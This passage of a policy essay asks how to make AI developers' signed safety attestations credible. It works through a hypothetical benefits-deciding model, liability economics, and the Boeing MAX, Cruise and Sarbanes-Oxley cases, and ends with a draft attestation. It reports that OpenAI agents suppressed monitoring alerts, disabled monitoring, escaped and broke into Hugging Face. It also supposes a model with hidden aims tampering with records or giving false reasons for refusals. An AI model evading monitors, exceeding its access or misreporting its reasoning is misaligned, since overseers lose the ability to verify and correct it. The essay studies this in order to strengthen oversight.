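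*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* finds this problem among companies that sell AI legal help, many of which are young and have little money. These companies also often limit their liability by contract, and their customers may be unable to sue because they can't afford a lawyer. People whom a benefits model wrongly refused could also be unable to afford one.

Frontier developers are better able to pay. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, but many AI start-ups might not. Some of the paper's figures are out of date. It valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market,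 in November 2026. A company can't spend its market value, but one worth that much could probably raise $2.5 billion.

A rich developer might still sell its riskiest systems through a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard such an arrangement if the companies had set it up to unreasonably avoid liability and it would otherwise have kept the state from recovering penalties or damages. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. SB 53 has no equivalent to either provision.

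### Making the officer pay

A fine on the company may have little effect on the person who signs the attestation. Suppose an officer owns 0.01 per cent of the developer's shares and would receive a $5 million bonus for closing the sale. If shareholders bore the full $2.5 billion fine, the officer's share would be $250,000. With a 20 per cent chance of a penalty, the officer would expect to lose $50,000 and gain $5 million.

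A personal fine would have to exceed $25 million to deter this officer, who might be unable to pay that much. The company might also reimburse the officer unless the law prohibited it. But the officer would have to serve any prison sentence personally, which is one reason the threat of a perjury charge worried SB 1047's opponents so much.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that a state should imprison offenders only when the largest fine they can pay is too small, because imprisonment is a burden on everyone. They also prefer to combine prison with a fault-based rule. If the threat works, people meet the standard and nobody goes to prison, whereas under strict liability some people would go to prison however careful they had been. By this reasoning, prison is a much better penalty for an officer who knowingly lies about test results than for one whose careful statement turns out to be wrong.

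Personal liability can also lead an officer who fears prosecution to discourage staff from putting bad news in writing. A careful officer may refuse to sign, and the company could then give the job to someone more willing to take the risk.

### Confessions and whistleblowers

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a state can lower the penalty for offenders who report themselves and still deter offenses just as well. Suppose a developer gains $500 million from a lie and has a one-in-five chance of being fined $2.6 billion for it. If it stays silent, its expected fine is $520 million. If the fine for confessing is $510 million, the developer does better to confess, but it still loses more than it gained from the lie.

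If the state reduced the fine to $50 million, a developer could lie, confess and keep most of the profit. But a developer that promptly corrected an honest mistake should pay little or nothing, because otherwise it would have a reason to hide the mistake. An early correction would also let the agency pass the affected claims to its officers. Under SB 53, a developer that stayed silent about a false statement would expect to lose only $200,000 from a single fine, so the state has very little to offer for a confession. Even a large reduction wouldn't protect the developer from lawsuits or lost customers.

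Employees can raise the chance of detection because they may know that a statement is false long before outsiders do. Suppose ten employees know about a lie and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 40 per cent. If better legal protection raised each person's chance to 10 per cent, the total would rise to 65 per cent. But if the developer let only two people know, each with a 5 per cent chance of reporting the lie, the total would fall to about 10 per cent. Whistleblowers also cannot reveal a fault that nobody has found.

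SB 53's ban on retaliating against safety staff puts much of the burden of proof on the developer. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer has to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The act's protection for whistleblowers has gaps. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the concessions to the bill's opponents, so outside testers may have less protection than the staff whose work they check. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that whistleblowers can obtain only court orders and legal fees under the act, which may not be enough for an employee who expects to lose a lucrative career in AI.

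SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for an officer to sign a statement and later claim that nobody had mentioned the problem. However, OpenAI's staff missed important connections between its incidents within weeks, so a quarterly report could arrive too late.

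SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an engineer who knew that the developer had understated the benefits model's wrongful refusals, because the lie doesn't concern catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might, since it covers employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken other state or federal laws.

### Penalties for power that is hard to take back

All these calculations assume that the state can still punish the developer when the falsehood comes out, which becomes less certain as a model gains authority. This is an inference from the deterrence condition, which economists developed for ordinary offences rather than for AI systems that hold power.

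If *r* is the chance that the state is still able and willing to impose the penalty, the fine has to exceed *g*/(*pr*), and no fine is large enough if *r* is zero. In the example, the minimum rises from $2.5 billion to $5 billion if *r* is one half, and to $25 billion if *r* is one tenth.

Once the agency has dismissed its case officers, for example, a fine that bankrupted the developer could stop the payments to claimants. Officials might then accept a small settlement or even rescue the company, and the developer could foresee this before signing the attestation. Trout describes a related problem, charity hazard, in which companies take less care because they expect a government bailout to limit their losses.

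The state also needs evidence, and a model with enough access might be able to interfere with it. Boone reports that California's attorney general drew attention to an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a benefits model could interfere with the agency's records in the same way, prosecutors might struggle to prove what it had done. A system with power over the police or the courts could threaten enforcement more directly.

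In such cases the developer may have enough money to pay but still escape liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants who can't pay from those who escape liability, which earlier writers had treated as the same problem. Suppose two developers each cause $1 billion of harm. The first has only $200 million and always pays it, while the second can pay in full but has to do so only one time in five. Both expect to pay $200 million. If a court doubled the damages, the first would still pay $200 million, but the second would expect to pay $400 million. Doubling the damages fails if the second developer can escape every time.

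Delay can weaken a penalty even when the courts work normally. Ethicon released its first mesh implant in 1998, and its medical director testified that the company knew the risks when it launched its products. California sued in 2016, and the appeal court ruled in 2022. Legal time limits excluded statements made before October 2008, so the company paid no penalties for the first ten years. If a case over the benefits model took that long, the agency might have lost every officer who knew how to do the work without the model.

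The agency can keep the threat of a penalty credible by employing enough officers to resume handling the claims. It can also store the decision records where neither the model nor the developer can alter them.

### Bonds, insurance and warranties

A developer can put money at risk before the model takes over, so that nobody has to collect it later. For example, it could deposit a bond with an independent trustee and lose it if its statement proved false. In the running example, the bond would have to be more than $2.5 billion. If tying up money cost the developer 5 per cent a year, the bond would cost it more than $125 million annually. An honest developer would eventually get the bond back, while a liar would have a 20 per cent chance of losing it.

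A bond solves the problem of companies that can't pay a penalty, but it also excludes those that can't afford the deposit. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, makes a similar point about laws requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. The largest developers might therefore welcome a bond requirement that kept out their smaller rivals. Someone also has to decide whether the statement was false, and the trustee must be able to act even if the agency has come to depend on the developer.

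Insurance costs the developer less at the start, because many companies share the risk. Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, but can make them less careful if insurers can't, since someone else will pay for their mistakes. An insurer could check whether the benefits model's supplier rechecks a sample of refusals, and charge the supplier more if it doesn't. The insurer would have much more trouble pricing the risk of hidden aims.

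Insurers can also inspect their customers, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them without certain safeguards. But they sometimes compete by charging too little, and some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance could improve safety most where a catastrophe would harm people other than the developer's customers. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to buy cover from a specialist insurer, which they might own jointly. Even this scheme couldn't compensate for a disaster that destroyed the insurer and everyone it was meant to pay.

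A warranty would probably be more useful to the welfare agency. The developer could promise that the model would wrongly refuse no more than one valid claim in a thousand, and agree to pay $5,000 for each wrongful refusal above that rate. With 600,000 valid claims a year, the promised rate would allow 600 wrongful refusals. If the true rate were one in fifty, the model would wrongly refuse 12,000 claims, and the developer would owe $57 million.

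Nobody would have to prove that the developer had lied or been careless. If officers rechecked a random 2 per cent of refusals, they would find about 240 mistakes, compared with 12 at the promised rate. Because the agency would almost certainly notice the difference, the payments would only need to exceed what the developer gained by exaggerating. The money should go mainly to the claimants, since an agency that profited from wrongful refusals would have less reason to prevent them.

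The developer couldn't offer a similar warranty against hidden aims, because the two sides would have no agreed way to tell whether it had broken its promise. Even the warranty on refusals would work only while the agency kept enough officers to calculate what the developer owed.

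## What happened where makers certify their own products

Makers in several industries already vouch for their own work, much as an AI developer might. Since 2002, the heads of American listed companies have certified their companies' accounts under threat of prison. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. California required makers of driverless cars to certify them before putting them on public roads, and the US government required its software suppliers to attest that they had developed their software securely. All these makers knew more about their work than the people relying on them and gained from a favourable answer, so their record gives some idea of what signatures, fines and the loss of permission can do.

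### Executives who sign the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that as far as they know it contains no materially false statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances.

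The officers also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that should produce accurate figures and alert them to problems. If officers had to vouch only for what they personally knew, they would have a reason to know as little as possible. A similar duty might have helped at OpenAI in July 2026, when the people handling the agents' escape didn't know what another team had seen in May.

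Under Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the violation is wilful, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million. Under the March 2024 draft of SB 1047, which relied on California's ordinary perjury law, the maximum was four years in prison.

In 2003, Richard Scrushy became the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He had founded HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five who had served as finance chief, and several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, in a shareholders'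 lawsuit that required much less proof than the criminal case, a state judge found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

Scrushy's acquittal shows how hard it is to prove what a chief executive knew, even when five finance chiefs testify against him. The duty to sign may still have had an effect. Two of those finance chiefs admitted to certifying false accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, alleged that in mid-2002 senior officers told Scrushy they were worried about the coming certification, and he agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings. If so, the prospect of signing made people at HealthSouth hesitate to continue the fraud, but they still didn't confess to it.

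Economists have looked for a wider effect in share prices. In June 2002, a month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, used the deadline as a natural experiment. If certification gave investors new information, share prices should have risen at companies that certified and fallen at those that missed the deadline. The study found neither reaction. Haslem's explanation was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007).

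*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports a different result from the same order. On average, companies whose officers certified their accounts earned positive abnormal returns, meaning their shares did better than overall market movements would predict. Another study found no such effect, so it is unlikely to have been large.

Share prices also reflect only what investors learned. If a finance chief found and corrected an error before signing, the accounts would improve but the share price might not change.

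A company's certification of its accounts may reveal more when it is voluntary. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) finds that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to have used accounting choices to inflate their profits. The paper suggests that compulsory certification may therefore make other companies more credible too. That doesn't follow if the volunteers certified because they were already honest, since requiring other companies to certify wouldn't necessarily make them honest.

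Many frauds probably still go unnoticed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors, and their books drew unusual scrutiny. The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed nearly all their fraud. By comparing how much fraud came to light at Andersen's clients and at other companies, they estimated that people normally detect only about a third of frauds, and that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their evidence comes from the years around the Act's introduction, so it can't show how much fraud there would have been without the Act.

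Company accounts are a favourable case for self-attestation. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, the company produces the figures itself, and outside auditors check them. A developer could come close to this by certifying the benefits model's rate of wrongful refusals under a definition the agency had agreed to, but it has no comparable records for establishing whether the model has hidden aims.

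### How Boeing's staff came to approve Boeing's work

The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest case of a maker vouching that its own automated system was fit to hold authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives do this work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the flying public first.

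By November 2016, four months before it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. The FAA at first kept the approvals of two safety analyses covering MCAS, a new flight-control system, but handed both approvals to Boeing in the final few months. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* called the result "virtual self-certification".

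The case for letting an aircraft maker's staff do certification work for the FAA is much the same as the case for relying on an AI developer, since the engineers who designed the aircraft know it best. Such delegation has often worked. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. But it also found that the arrangement at Boeing didn't ensure that the staff doing this work were independent enough.

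### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) turned the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

Engineers use "authority" to mean how far such a system can move a control. In Boeing's original design, MCAS could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that commercial flights don't normally meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and more than quadrupled the limit, to 2.5 degrees.

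Boeing had previously given MCAS much less power on a military tanker. There it took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. On the MAX it could act repeatedly on readings from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, a Boeing employee assured a colleague who advised those representatives that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty.

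On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain later reported some of the warnings but not how the crew had solved the problem. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another bad sensor set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed 157 people.

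The pilots could in principle stop MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's power, but they had to work out within seconds what the aircraft was doing, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. A case officer has five days to block the benefits model's refusals, but the extra time would help little if nobody had told the officer that the model treats a missing tax record as undeclared income.

### What the regulator did not know

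Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 its employees recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

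The House committee's staff concede that this description was technically accurate, but it was misleading because it drew attention away from what was new. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on particular features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. An international team of regulators later concluded that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system.

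In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic". Pilots typically took about four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, which had no specific rule requiring Boeing to do so.

Boeing's request to change the 737 MAX manual shows how statements about a product can go out of date within hours. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. At 11.16 a.m. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. The official, who hadn't heard about the redesign, agreed. The House committee's staff could not determine whether Forkner had heard about it. In January 2017, according to an email the U.S. Department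 of Justice later quoted, a Boeing employee told the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope", which was no longer true by then.

Boeing responded that it had told the FAA many times about the expanded design of MCAS, and that FAA staff had watched the system operate during test flights. This is partly right. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news service, the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they didn't. Several certification engineers told the inspector general that they didn't get a full picture of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports the FAA's own conclusion that an independent reviewer couldn't have fully understood the system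 from Boeing's safety assessment.

An unfinished FAA review found no breach of the rules in the information Boeing had supplied about MCAS, and the inspector general agreed that Boeing and the agency had followed the established process. A Boeing officer could therefore have signed a largely true statement that the company had followed the certification process. The EU's declaration for benefits systems will also be a statement of compliance. Compliance has some value, but at Boeing it did not rule out a design in which one faulty sensor could make MCAS counteract the pilots.

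### What Boeing and one of its pilots paid

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted responsibility for two technical pilots who had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. It agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

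- $1.77 billion to airlines, for losses while they couldn't fly the MAX
- $500 million to the families of people who died
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

The penalty equalled what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. If the authorities caught one such deception in three, as Dyck and his co-authors estimate for corporate fraud, the penalty would have had to exceed about $730 million to deter it. Including compensation, Boeing paid roughly ten times what it had saved, but it owed the compensation because aircraft had crashed and regulators had grounded the rest. If the FAA had discovered the deception before anyone died, Boeing might have had to pay only the penalty.

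The US Justice Department decided in 2021 that Boeing didn't need an independent monitor, partly because it thought the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. In May 2024 it told the court that Boeing had broken their 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). A judge rejected the deal in December 2024.

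In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. Under the deal, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November because he believed he had no power to refuse, although in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit left the dismissal in place in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026) and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

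Forkner was the only person prosecutors put on trial. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS and so defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. Prosecutors couldn't convince a Texas jury that Forkner, who wrote the emails to the FAA, had set out to defraud anyone, and the jury acquitted him in March 2022. The managers who approved the redesign hadn't written those emails. An AI company could end up in the same position if the officer who signs the certification is not one of the engineers who last changed the model.

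Losing permission for the MAX to fly cost Boeing far more than the criminal penalty did. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash and kept it grounded in the United States for 20 months. Fortune (2020) put the losses in the billions of dollars. The compensation Boeing owed airlines was by itself seven times the penalty.

The FAA also took back some of the authority it had delegated. HSToday reports that when the agency recertified the MAX in November 2020, it determined for itself whether the design changes complied with the rules. But the FAA still had trouble testing the aircraft independently of Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

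In some ways Boeing had an easier task than an AI developer. MCAS was a small program that followed fixed rules, and engineers could calculate what it would do if a sensor failed. Someone at Boeing had seen the danger, or asked about it, years before the crashes, and an honest account of everything the company knew might have prevented them. The developer of a benefits model may not know of any such danger to disclose.

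### Cruise and the driverless-car permit

California asks makers of driverless cars for something unusually close to a statement of fitness. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company that wanted to offer driverless cars to the public had to certify to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), among other things, that the cars

- could not drive themselves outside the conditions they were designed for
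- were designed to obey traffic laws
- recorded data from before a collision
- could reach a safe state, such as stopping, if the technology failed

The company also had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied, from the results, that they were safe for public roads. An inspector could check most items on the list by examining the car and its records. But being "satisfied" is an opinion, and a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that the company did not hold it unless its own engineers had objected in writing.

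Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held such a permit. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the Cruise car didn't detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

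The next morning, Cruise employees described the accident to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the dragging, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. In the afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form called for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written report, even when it filed another one ten days after the accident.

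So the regulator had both a false description and an accurate recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with NHTSA. Even with an excellent system for gathering the facts, the company could still have left them out of the report.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise denied withholding the video from the department. The company soon stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country too.

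The three fines came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. The state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Fortune (2024) had reported that this fine could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. That November, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also accepted three years of supervision, during which prosecutors could revive the charge.

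Losing its permit did Cruise much more damage than the $2.1 million in fines. Fortune reported that the suspension and the scandal led to the removal of the company's leaders and the loss of about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, though the accident itself and the cost of developing the cars also contributed to that decision.

The regulators acted mainly in response to what Cruise told them about one accident. No court decided whether its original certification had been false, so the case is better evidence about honest reporting after a failure than about earlier promises of safety. A collision on a city street also attracts attention immediately, which a wrongful refusal of benefits may not.

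### Secure software, by attestation

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to software from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose customers included many US government agencies. The agencies installed the updates themselves, and nobody noticed the code for months. The government responded by asking its suppliers to vouch for their own methods.

In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producers of certain software before using it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the common form that followed as an attempt to standardise how agencies judged their suppliers. A supplier attested that it developed its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, kept records of where the code came from, and checked the software for weaknesses. The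 chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company signed the form, and a wilfully false statement could be a federal crime. A supplier could instead provide an assessment from an approved outside body.

These claims were about the supplier's own conduct, so the supplier could know they were true. But they were little evidence that the product was sound, since a company could follow every practice on the form and still ship a serious flaw.

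OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from working out requirements that suited their own needs, and failed to address the dangers of insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking them. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that agencies may still ask for the form if they find it useful.

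The objection about compliance is plausible, because a supplier's security budget is limited and time its engineers spend documenting a process is time away from fixing code. But Vought's memorandum includes no data on what the form cost or whether suppliers that signed it had fewer breaches. "Unproven" is a fair description of the form, which had applied across the government only since 2024, but it applies equally to the policy that replaced the form.

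Companies that sell to the government may not find the new arrangement easier. Under the common form, a supplier could prepare a single statement for all agencies, but Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) predicts that each agency will now develop its own requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) calls the new arrangement ad hoc and predicts that it will increase uncertainty for suppliers, though the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says that the old attestation had created uncertainty too.

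The case is too short to show whether attestations make software safer, but it does show that a government can stop requiring them before anyone has measured their effect. A welfare agency that based its checks of the benefits model on a nationally required form could find the form optional by the following year.

### How the cases compare

| Case | How measurable was the claim? | How soon did failure show? | Who could check? | Which did more, penalties or loss of permission? |
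|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Highly, under detailed accounting rules | Often after years, and perhaps never for two frauds in three | Outside auditors and the SEC | Penalties, though the best-known prosecution failed |
| Boeing's MCAS | Highly for the stabiliser's movement, less so for pilots' reactions | Less than 20 months after approval | The FAA, if the right staff had the right documents | Loss of permission |
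| Cruise | Highly for the account of the accident, poorly for the claim that the cars were safe | Within weeks for the false account | Regulators with the full video | Loss of permission |
| Secure software | Fairly well for working practices, poorly for security itself | Possibly months or years after an attack | Agencies that asked for records, and outside assessors | Unknown, because OMB withdrew the duty so early |

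Boeing's and Cruise's regulators both had evidence of the truth. FAA test staff knew that MCAS had grown more powerful, and NHTSA had the video of the dragging. But nobody at either agency compared the company's description with the other evidence. This is slightly hopeful for a welfare agency, which will receive a stream of appeals that it can compare with the developer's figures. It is less hopeful for claims that can't be checked against a second record.

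The criminal cases also depended on what individuals knew. Juries acquitted both Scrushy and Forkner, although each company had plainly misled somebody. Large organisations divide their knowledge among many people, as OpenAI did in July 2026, so a prosecutor may struggle to prove that any one person lied.

A regulator can suspend a permit without first establishing what anyone at the company knew. California suspended Cruise in 22 days, but the criminal fine took more than a year. The FAA grounded the MAX within three days of the second crash, while the criminal case against Boeing was still in the courts seven years later. A suspension also costs a company more the longer it lasts and the more business the company has to lose, so the penalty grows with the company, unlike a fixed fine. Suspension puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot resume business until it has shown that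 the product is safe.

Regulators can be slow to use this power. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash, and in that time a second crash killed 157 people. According to the House committee's staff, the FAA was the last aviation authority in the world to ground the aircraft. Every day of a grounding harms airlines and passengers as well as the manufacturer, which gives a regulator a respectable reason to wait for more evidence.

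California has no comparable power over frontier developers, because SB 53 doesn't require them to hold a permit. A welfare agency could give itself such a power in its contract by keeping the right to reduce the benefits model to an adviser at any time. Airlines had other aircraft when the FAA grounded the MAX, and people in San Francisco could take an ordinary taxi when Cruise stopped. The agency would have to rely on its case officers, so it could use its right only if it still employed them.

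## What a checkable attestation would contain

The welfare agency could require a signed statement from the developer as a condition of the contract. A statement of facts that somebody could check against a record would be more useful than one saying only that the benefits model was "fit to decide claims", which hardly anyone could test. The agency would then decide whether those facts justify giving the model authority.

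### A draft for the benefits model

The draft below is for a model that decides routine claims on its own and passes the rest to staff. The figures are invented. Suppose 400,000 of the agency's million claims a year are routine, 240,000 of those are valid, and the agency will accept at most one wrongful refusal per thousand valid claims.

1. This statement concerns version 4.2 of the benefits model, which has the digital fingerprint in Annex A. The model may decide claims of up to $800 a month from applicants with one employer. It may not decide claims from applicants with irregular earnings, stop a payment that has already begun, or decide a case that the agency's published rules do not cover.
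2. The agency can take back any of these decisions within one working day, without the company's consent.
3. The company ran 14 tests of this version on benefits claims, and Annex B gives all the results. In the largest, the model wrongly refused 6 of 12,000 valid claims of the kind it may decide. In another, it wrongly refused 12 of 300 valid claims from applicants with irregular earnings.
4. The company did not test claims written in languages other than English, or how the model behaves when no officer reviews its work. It knows of no test that could establish that the model has no hidden aims, and does not claim that it has none.
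5. Two of the nine people who tested the model advised against this statement, because the model sometimes gave reasons for a refusal that did not match the records it had used. Annex C contains their unedited note.
6. The chief technology officer signs after reading the test reports, the note in Annex C and the incident log, and after questioning the head of every team that tested or monitored the model.
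7. This statement lapses if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources of records, if officers who recheck a random 10 per cent of refusals find 12 or more wrongful ones in a quarter, or if the company learns of an incident that makes any clause untrue. The model may then only advise until the company signs a new statement.
8. This statement expires on 30 June 2027.

| Clause | Who could check it | Access needed | What a falsehood would look like |
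|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority and limits | The agency | Its own decision records, and the fingerprint of the model in use | The supplied model is a cheaper version than the one named |
| 2. Withdrawal | The agency | A trial day without the model | The payment system will not accept officers' decisions unless the company changes its settings |
| 3. Tests and results | An outside auditor | Test logs, the claims used and the model itself | The company ran 20 tests and listed the best 14 |
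| 4. What was not tested | An outside auditor | Internal test plans and interviews with testers | The company tested claims in Spanish, got bad results and listed Spanish as untested |
| 5. Doubts and dissent | An auditor or investigator | Original messages and private interviews | Three testers objected, and a manager moved one of them to another team before the count |
| 6. The signer | An investigator | Records of who opened which files, and the people questioned | The officer read a two-page summary |
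| 7. Events that end it | The agency and an auditor | Officers' rechecks, and the company's log of changes and incidents | The company changed the model's instructions in March and told nobody |
| 8. Expiry | Anyone | The statement | Sales staff still show it to other agencies in August |

The test results in clause 3 include failures but still support the agency's limit. Six wrongful refusals in 12,000 valid claims allow 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, about the same as no wrongful refusals in 3,000. The agency can also study the six mistakes from the larger test. The model may not decide claims from applicants with irregular earnings because its error rate for them is 4 per cent.

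To use its right of withdrawal under clause 2, the agency would need about 91 officers to handle the routine claims by hand, assuming each decides 20 a day for 220 days a year, or 4,400 in total. It could test whether they were ready by switching the model off for a day.

The limit of 12 wrongful refusals in clause 7 is a compromise. If the model's error rate were exactly one in a thousand, the officers' sample would contain about six wrongful refusals a quarter, and would reach 12 or more by chance in about 2 per cent of quarters. The chance of reaching the limit in any one quarter would rise to 54 per cent if the true rate doubled and 95 per cent if it tripled. The officers would have to recheck about 16,000 refusals a year, which is enough work for about four people.

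Companies seldom publish internal dissent, but it can be the earliest warning an outsider gets. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a clause on dissent could lead managers to choose testers who won't object, so an auditor should talk to people who have left the team. Whistleblower protection would also help.

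Clause 6 requires the signer to question every team because OpenAI's teams failed to share what they knew before the Hugging Face break-in. This requirement goes further than the officer's statement in California's SB 1047.

### What a frontier audit would cover

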